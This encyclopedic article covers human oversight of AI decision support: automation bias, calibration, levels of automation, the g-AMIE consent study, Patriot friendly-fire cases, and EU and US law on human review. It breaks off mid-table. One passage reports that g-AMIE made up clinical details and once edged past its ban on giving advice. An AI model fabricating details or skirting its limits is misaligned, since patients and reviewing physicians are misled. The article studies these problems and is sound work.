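# Escalation to humans and trust contracts in AI decision support for high-stakes decisions

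## AI decision support and the person who decides

In AI decision support, an artificial intelligence system gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, banks to assess loan applications, welfare agencies to screen claims and armed forces to pick out possible targets. In most of these settings a person remains responsible for the outcome, though some systems now act without waiting for a person to decide. Anyone who introduces such a system has to set rules for which decisions it may make alone and when it must escalate a case, meaning pass it to a human. A trust contract is a written record of those rules.

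The human role in AI decision support is usually called oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a clinician who merely happens to sit in front of the screen does not qualify; somebody has to assign the job, train people for it and give them time to do it.

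### From input to effect

A laboratory analyser gives a doctor a number to interpret, while AI decision support also supplies the interpretation. Sánchez (2026) draws this contrast in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the clinical evidence. The AI's output may be a score, such as the probability that a head scan shows a bleed, or a flag, such as a box around a suspicious patch of a mammogram. It may also be a recommendation, such as "abnormal, refer", or a complete draft decision ready to sign.

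These forms differ in how much work they take to check. A radiologist can look at a flagged patch in seconds, whereas checking a finished diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading of mammograms raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%, but access to a language model did not measurably improve doctors' reasoning about complex written cases. Sánchez suggests that the difference in checking effort explains these results, though no trial has tested this directly.

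As an example, an invented service handles 1,000 requests a day to renew repeat prescriptions. A patient asks for three more months of a blood-pressure tablet that requires regular kidney tests. The system reads the request, the medication list and the latest blood results, and recommends renewal with a stated confidence of 90%. A pharmacist sees the recommendation and signs it. The order goes to a pharmacy, and the patient collects the tablets and starts taking them.

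A person can step in at several points along that path. The service's managers can exclude certain drugs from the system. The pharmacist can refuse to sign, the dispensing pharmacy can query the order, and someone can still telephone the patient after the drug has been collected. A safety officer who reads the weekly totals can suspend renewals for every drug that depends on kidney function. Gaube and colleagues treat the officer's role as a separate layer of oversight, because the officer looks for patterns across many cases while the pharmacist looks at one.

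They describe the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening within each layer. Here the pharmacist notices that the kidney test is fourteen months old, judges whether that makes renewal unsafe, decides against it and changes the order. If any step fails, the tablets go out as recommended.

### Authority, override and escalation

Authority is the right to make a decision take effect, not just to advise on it. A pharmacist has authority if no order goes out until they sign it. The screen could look the same when orders go out automatically after an hour unless the pharmacist objects, but in that case the system has authority and the pharmacist has a veto that expires after an hour.

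*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) requires that a human's choice shape the final outcome. When a physician disputes a system's diagnosis, the software must accept the correction and act on it. Gaube and colleagues likewise count permission to act among the preconditions for intervening, along with skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

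An override is a person's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Escalation passes a case from the system to a person who has authority to decide it, usually because a rule requires it. For instance, a rule might send a pharmacist every prescription renewal for which the system's confidence is below 85%, a cut-off called the escalation threshold. Sending the renewal to a receptionist who cannot refuse it would not count as escalation.

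### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude toward a system, while reliance is acting on its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance especially when the system is too complex to fully understand in practice, as it normally is for users of modern AI. But reliance doesn't always match trust. A pharmacist who distrusts the prescription renewal system may rely on it anyway if she has 300 requests to clear by noon.

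Users' reported trust in a system can also fall much less than its performance does. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Their average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Half of the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence in these first judgements also fell, although their unaided accuracy did not.

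*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured behaviour directly. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because someone who approves everything from a system that is right 96% of the time will make few mistakes without exercising any judgement.

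Over-reliance has two overlapping sources, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its error rate warrants. A pharmacist who stops opening patients' records is complacent if the system makes enough errors to justify opening them. Automation bias is following automated advice despite evidence against it, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A pharmacist shows this bias by signing off on a recommendation after seeing a result in the patient's record that contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention is central to both. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also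 found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

Automation bias produces errors of two types:

- An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. The system misreads a kidney result and recommends halving a dose, and the pharmacist halves it.
- An error of omission is missing what the system did not flag. A hospital has just prescribed a drug that interacts dangerously with the patient's tablets, no warning appears, and the pharmacist signs.

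Omissions are the harder type to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when it had no alert feature.

### Calibration

An escalation rule based on confidence works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the cases given 90% confidence should turn out right. Suppose the renewal system is perfectly calibrated and sorts its 1,000 daily requests into three groups.

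| Stated confidence | Requests | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| 90% | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 957 | 43 |

Now suppose the system is correct on only 120 of the 150 requests in the middle group. It is overconfident there, because its accuracy is 80%, not the stated 90%. The group contains 30 errors instead of the 15 the managers planned for, though each individual screen looks the same as before.

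A confidence score can also be calibrated without being useful. A system that gave every request a score of 95.7% would be perfectly calibrated over the day, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which requests to send to a pharmacist. The scores have to match the system's accuracy on average and also separate risky requests from safe ones.

Checking either property requires the outcomes of many cases, so a person reviewing one case at a time cannot do it. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later evaluated it across 38,455 hospitalisations and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been using it routinely without recognising this, because each of them saw the alerts one patient at a time.

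### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In the 99% group, one renewal in a hundred is wrong. Any given run of 200 has about a 13% chance of being entirely correct (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). After reviewing such a run, a pharmacist who expects the next renewal to be correct will nearly always be right, but the service pays for the review to catch the exceptions.

Psychologists have studied this problem in people who search images for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original laboratory work, in which observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14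 radiologists, where cancers then made up about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, with cancer in half, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The two readings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also consider the habit sensible in most of life, where a report of something very rare is usually a mistake.

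When targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, how much evidence an observer needs to report a target. Rarity made observers' criterion much stricter but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. For the renewal service, this would mean that a pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose as well as before and still let more of them through, because a doubtful dose now looks like another false alarm.

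Immediate feedback made the shift larger, probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Many workplaces give little such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect there. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be inflated. The exact percentages should not be applied to reviewing an AI's answer, because searching an image is a different task.

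In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. If the result holds up, the alertness that follows a visible failure can fade after a single correct task.

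### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Many systems are now accurate enough that a reviewer can improve only a minority of decisions. In the example above, the pharmacist has 43 errors to find and 957 correct recommendations to leave alone. Suppose the pharmacist corrects 60% of the errors (the catch rate) and wrongly changes 2% of the correct recommendations (the false correction rate). A day's review of 1,000 recommendations then removes about 26 errors and adds about 19, for a net reduction of about seven.

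Some experiments had worse results than that. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, participants scored 81% in the first round, when their AI was right 90% of the time. Once the AI began to fail, participants did better than the AI, which is the argument for keeping people involved, but they still did worse than people working unaided.

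The person who decides remains the official safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. According to a September 2026 article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

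Designing a better arrangement starts with assigning authority, including any the law reserves to a person, so that everyone knows what a reviewer can change. The designer then studies how people actually review cases, because an escalation rule that assumes pharmacists are perfectly attentive will send them the wrong cases. The rule determines how many cases arrive each day, and therefore how many reviewers the service must employ. Next, the designer plans the review itself and writes the trust contract, which records the limits, the evidence and who takes over when a condition fails. Finally, the designer tests the arrangement and may revise any of the earlier choices based on the results.

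## Dividing authority between the person and the system

A system can take over part of a decision and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The prescription-renewal service might automatically fetch every blood result and work out whether the patient's kidney function is stable, but leave the choice and the signature to the pharmacist.

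An older scale covers the choosing and the acting in finer steps. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised it for machines that people operate remotely under water. The US Federal Aviation Administration later included a version in a design standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003). From low to high, its ten levels are:

1. The system offers no assistance.
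2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It acts if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides that this is necessary.
10. It acts without any human intervention.

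Authority passes from the person to the system between levels 5 and 6, where required approval gives way to a veto that expires.

Official labels often obscure who has authority to decide. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several scales for autonomous ships. The American Bureau of Shipping applies the label "human in the loop" both to a timed veto and to a ship that acts first and informs the crew afterwards. A British industry code calls a decision with a timed veto "shared". Bureau Veritas, a certification company, is clearer because it lists who has authority to decide separately from who starts the action. At one of its levels, the system starts the action but a person must confirm it, so the person still has authority.

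### Five working arrangements

Most decision support uses one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them. You can tell who has authority in a given arrangement by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | In the renewal service | If the pharmacist does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system recommends, and the pharmacist writes the order | No order goes out |
| Consent | The system prepares the order, and the pharmacist approves it | No order goes out |
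| Veto | The system sends the order after an hour unless the pharmacist stops it | The order goes out |
| Second check | The pharmacist writes the order, and the system warns of possible mistakes | The pharmacist's order goes out despite the warning |
| Split caseload | The system renews routine requests and passes on the rest | Routine orders go out, and the rest wait |

Advice and consent have the same default but require different amounts of work. Under advice, a pharmacist has to write the order, which means at least choosing a drug and a dose. Under consent, the order is already prepared, so the pharmacist can agree with one click, but disagreeing may require a phone call to the patient's doctor.

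When an AI system reviews a person's decision, the person keeps authority only if they can dismiss its warnings. Clinicians in Kenyan clinics can do this with Penda Health's AI Consult, which reviews their decisions. If a system instead blocked an order until the pharmacist lowered the dose, it would have a veto over the pharmacist.

A split caseload needs a rule for the cases that wait. Suppose the service's managers, worried about delays, decide that any request still unread after 48 hours will go out automatically. The pharmacists then have only a veto, and the most requests will go out unread in the weeks when the pharmacists are busiest.

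The defaults matter most when the pharmacist can't review every request. Suppose the pharmacist gets through only 700 of the 1,000 requests. Under consent, 300 patients wait for their tablets. Under veto, those 300 renewals go out unread, and at the service's overall error rate of 4.3%, about 13 of them are wrong. Under a split caseload in which the system handles the 800 requests at 99% confidence, the pharmacist has time for the other 200, but about eight wrong renewals go out every day, regardless of how busy the pharmacist is. Holding everything back can also cause harm, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets can end up in hospital.

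### Matching the arrangement to the decision

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The paper treats delegation as a kind of contract and proposes a framework without testing it experimentally. The framework deals largely with AI agents that delegate to one another, but the characteristics apply equally well when a person delegates to a system. Five of them matter most in high-stakes decisions. The table applies these five to two medical decisions: renewing a blood-pressure tablet for a stable patient, and stopping chemotherapy for a patient with advanced cancer.

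| Property | Renewing the tablet | Stopping chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how much harm a mistake does | Usually little, occasionally a lot | Months of life lost, or months of pointless sickness |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo it | Fully, until the patient takes the tablets | Hardly at all |
| Ease of verification: what it takes to check the result | A few minutes with the patient's record | Nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out |
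| Uncertainty: how unclear the facts and prospects are | Low if the blood tests are recent | High |
| Subjectivity: how far success depends on preference | Low | High, because patients weigh time against comfort differently |

The renewal suits a split caseload. The chemotherapy decision suits advice, though the system can still do much of the earlier work, such as assembling the records and estimating survival with and without treatment. The patient and the oncologist then make the choice.

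Tomašev and colleagues would give a system standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed. In fields such as healthcare, they would grant permission for one task at a time, with mandatory human approval where appropriate. If a task fails and its effects can be undone, they would let the work pass automatically to another agent, but if the task is critical and irreversible, they would require the system to stop or bring in a person.

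Other guidance is stricter. The FAA standard recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option when tasks involve greater uncertainty and risk. That is level 4 on the ten-level scale, so it rules out even an order that a person can approve with one click. Liu and Xu also confine AI to a supporting role in high-risk work such as surgery, but allow it full autonomy over routine tasks such as data entry.

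The five properties can conflict. A suspicious card payment may not be fraud, and wrongly freezing the card may leave a customer stranded at a petrol station. But the bank can unfreeze a card in minutes, and waiting for an employee to review the payment gives a thief time to keep spending. It therefore makes sense for the bank's system to freeze the card before an employee reviews the payment, even though the uncertainty is high.

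A designer can also change some of the properties. Renewing a prescription for one month instead of three limits the harm from a mistake, and holding each order for a day before dispatch makes more mistakes reversible. Requiring a recent kidney test reduces the uncertainty. Any of these may cost less than another reviewer. Subjectivity is much harder to remove, because more data about a tumour will not show how the patient wants to spend the next six months.

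### Consent in a simulated clinic

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a consent arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A separate AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

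A physician then reads the write-up alongside the full transcript. The physician can edit any part of the write-up, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no advice until the physician acts. Because the review happens afterward, no physician has to attend the interview.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups who worked under the same ban on advice: 20 primary care physicians in their first years of practice, and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases, and each case went once to g-AMIE and once to each group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the write-ups without knowing who had produced them. Independent physicians then rated the interviews, the write-ups and the final decisions, and an AI rater scored the diagnoses against the known answers.

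| Share of cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The g-AMIE system mostly followed the ban on advice. Raters found no definite violations, but only one rater judged each conversation, and the boundary of what counts as advice is vague. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful.

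The review improved accuracy less. The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in about 22%, while their edits to the other groups' diagnoses tended to improve them. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this may partly be regression towards the mean, since a very good first draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers did correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and they improved its follow-up plans. But the independent physicians judged that in 43% of cases the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

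Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. This figure is only indicative because the g-AMIE trial included no ordinary consultations.

The comparison with clinicians deserves caution. The researchers built the workflow around the AI, and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses while they talk to a patient, so the ban on doing so may have disrupted their reasoning. The patients were actors who could only type. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors. Requiring the physician's consent kept authority with the physician but did not reliably improve the diagnosis. This finding about review is harder to attribute to commercial interest, because it reflects poorly on the arrangement the company was proposing.

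### When there is no time to object

A physician can leave a g-AMIE case until the afternoon, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to respond. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at them. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS by a psychologist who worked on the system.

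During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, such friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war.

A British inquiry examined the loss of the Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no answer. The crew fired, as their self-defence rules allowed. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports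 that they had 60 seconds to decide.

Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry also criticised the battery's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them.

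By the British account, this was consent, since the crew launched the missile. A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, suggests that the Patriot force as a whole operated differently. The panel found that "the operating protocol was largely automatic", as quoted by MIT Technology Review. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

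Both accounts can be true, because under enough time pressure consent works much like a veto. The crew had the system's classification, an unanswered query and about a minute. They needed a reason to believe the system was wrong in order to hold fire, and no independent source could give them one in time. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar.

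More formal authority would not have solved this by itself. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that operators had become worse at keeping track of aircraft because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. A veto or a consent rule works only if the person has enough time to get evidence from outside the system and enough skill to use it. Where that is impossible, the protection has to come earlier. For example, the Patriot's criteria could have been limited to the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

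### Whether some decisions must stay with a person

One view is that if a system became more accurate than any pharmacist or physician, authority should pass to it, because the people affected would suffer fewer mistakes. Another view is that some decisions must stay with a person, however accurate the system becomes.

The renewal service shows how the second view can add mistakes. If a new version got only 10 requests in 1,000 wrong, instead of 43, and the pharmacist's catch rate stayed at 60% and the false correction rate at 2%, review would remove six errors a day and add about 20. Requiring the pharmacist's decision would then cause about 14 extra mistakes a day, so accuracy would no longer be a reason to keep the review.

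Legitimacy is one possible reason to reserve a decision for people. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue that certain steps "resist delegation regardless of agent capability". They developed the idea for a research method in which people sort interviews and other texts into categories. An AI may propose a category, but a category is adequate only if the researchers can defend it in argument, so they must make the decision themselves. In their proposed design, the software cannot apply the categories until people have discussed and validated them. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested how it affects anyone's work.

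A patient's consent to surgery is a more familiar case. Even if a system could predict her answer correctly 99% of the time, its prediction would not be consent. The same is true of voting. But whether a head scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on who looks at it, so the argument gives no reason to keep that judgement for a radiologist.

Many public decisions fall between these examples. A decision to refuse a disability benefit depends partly on medical facts and partly on a judgement about what a society owes its members. Lehle and Kaesmayr's criterion does not settle such a case. A critic could also object that the criterion lets anyone make a step non-delegable by writing a human into its definition. A defender then has to explain what important thing would be lost if a machine made the benefit decision, beyond the fact that officials have always made it.

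Accountability is the other common reason for keeping people in control. Liu and Xu argue that if people give up control completely, nobody can clearly be held responsible when things go wrong. They draw on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose account of human control grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. That account requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons for and against the action, and that someone own the process.

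Having a person sign off on each case may satisfy neither condition. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for an arrangement in which people without meaningful control are there to take the blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures. Much of what went wrong came from criteria, rules and training that other people had set.

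Accountability therefore seems to require people with real power over the system, but they need not be the people who handle each case. A chief pharmacist who chooses which drugs the system may renew, studies its errors and can switch it off has more control over the harm than a colleague who signs hundreds of orders a day. A patient whose renewal the system refuses may still want a person to look at her case and explain the refusal. An appeal to someone who can reverse the decision would meet that demand without requiring a person to sign every renewal.

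Assigning authority by outcomes requires an agreed measure, and the chemotherapy decision has none because a good result depends on what the patient values. Somebody has to choose a measure before comparing a person with a system, since the comparison can't determine which measure to use. A short trial may also miss slow effects. Tomašev and colleagues expect people who stop doing routine work to lose the skills they need when the system fails, and suggest occasionally giving them tasks that the system could have handled.

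For questions of fact, such as whether a renewal is safe, the case for following measured results is stronger, provided that named people are accountable for the system and can withdraw it. Consent and the choice of aims belong with people, however accurate the system is. Mixed decisions, such as benefit refusals, remain open to argument, but designers may have limited freedom because the law already reserves some of these decisions for a human.

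## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

The law settles some of these design choices. In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement. Some US states reserve particular decisions for licensed professionals. Negligence law determines who pays when someone is harmed, which gives reviewers their own reasons to agree or disagree with a system.

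### Oversight under the AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in credit scoring, hiring, policing, public benefits and medicine. Purely military systems are exempt, so the Act would not apply to a Patriot battery. The duties are divided between the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the renewal example, the software company is the provider and the renewal service is the deployer.

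Article 14 mainly binds the provider. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the system must enable the overseer to do five things:

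| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the renewal service |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The pharmacist knows that the system often misreads records from one hospital |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Training covers automation bias |
| Interpret its output correctly | The pharmacist knows that one in ten recommendations at 90% confidence should turn out wrong |
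| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The pharmacist can refuse a renewal or cancel one that has gone out |
| Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | The pharmacist can halt all renewals without losing the requests in the queue |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. A split caseload could therefore comply, as long as someone can step in and stop the 800 routine renewals. A one-hour veto looks more doubtful when no pharmacist can read the queue within the hour, because nobody could then use the power to override.

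The awareness requirement may achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes how responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the workload and deadlines that tempt a pharmacist to stop checking.

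Article 14 also gives the overseer the power to override the system but does not specify when to use it. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, raised this objection to the draft Act in 2023, and the final text does not resolve it. They point out that a person can wrongly override a system as well as wrongly trust it.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

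The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A receptionist without the authority to refuse a renewal would not meet this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. For many high-risk uses, the deployer must tell people that a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

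"Necessary support" presumably includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that the person must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle this kind of requirement. An inspector can confirm in a few seconds that a stop button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether pharmacists notice wrong doses.

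These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Software that recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device, so the 2028 date would probably apply to the renewal service.

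The postponement came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation also softens a separate duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. The wording of the duty to assign competent overseers did not change, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

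### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if it is necessary for a contract or if the law authorises it. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to have a human intervene.

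Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person sign whatever the system produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. The bank makes the lending decision, so SCHUFA's score could be seen as only a preparatory step.

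The question was whether a credit score could count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, explains that nobody disputed that the scores were automatic or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them, which would leave the applicant without protection.

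The ruling concerned two separate organisations. It did not cover an employee who approves the output of their own employer's system, though the same reasoning could apply. It also did not specify how often a person must disagree with a score to count as the decision-maker.

An acceptance rate alone can't show whether a person is really deciding. In the renewal service, a pharmacist who never made a mistake would still accept 957 of 1,000 recommendations, which looks much like "almost all cases". Another pharmacist could reach the same number by rejecting 43 at random. The service would also need evidence about which recommendations pharmacists reject and what they looked at before deciding.

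A split caseload raises the question more directly, because no person takes part in the 800 routine renewals. If a renewal affects the patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, the service needs one of its exceptions. Because renewals involve health data, contractual necessity is not enough on its own, and the service would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

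Article 22 may change. In 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it in the same legislative package that delayed the AI Act. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

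### Decisions reserved for a professional

Some laws go further and specify who must decide. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. This person must consider, among other things, the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

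An insurer's system can still assemble the file and suggest an answer. In the terms used earlier, California permits advice and probably consent, but it prohibits a veto arrangement in which denials go out unless a physician objects. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy similarly bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently, but allows it to draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Utah has moved in the other direction, with pilots in which AI handles some prescriptions.

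Under a narrower rule in the AI Act, police who use AI to identify someone from recorded footage may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

Reserving a decision for a person gives them the authority to make it but cannot ensure that they use that authority. A physician could sign a hundred suggested denials in an hour and be recorded on each as the decision-maker. California's list of factors to consider gives a patient grounds to challenge such a denial, but the patient would first have to find out how the physician reached it.

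### Liability and the pressure to agree

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that few precedents exist for doctors who use AI, so researchers have turned to mock jurors.

The main study is by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They gave more than 1,300 people a written case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version, but the role of the AI varied. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants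 who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
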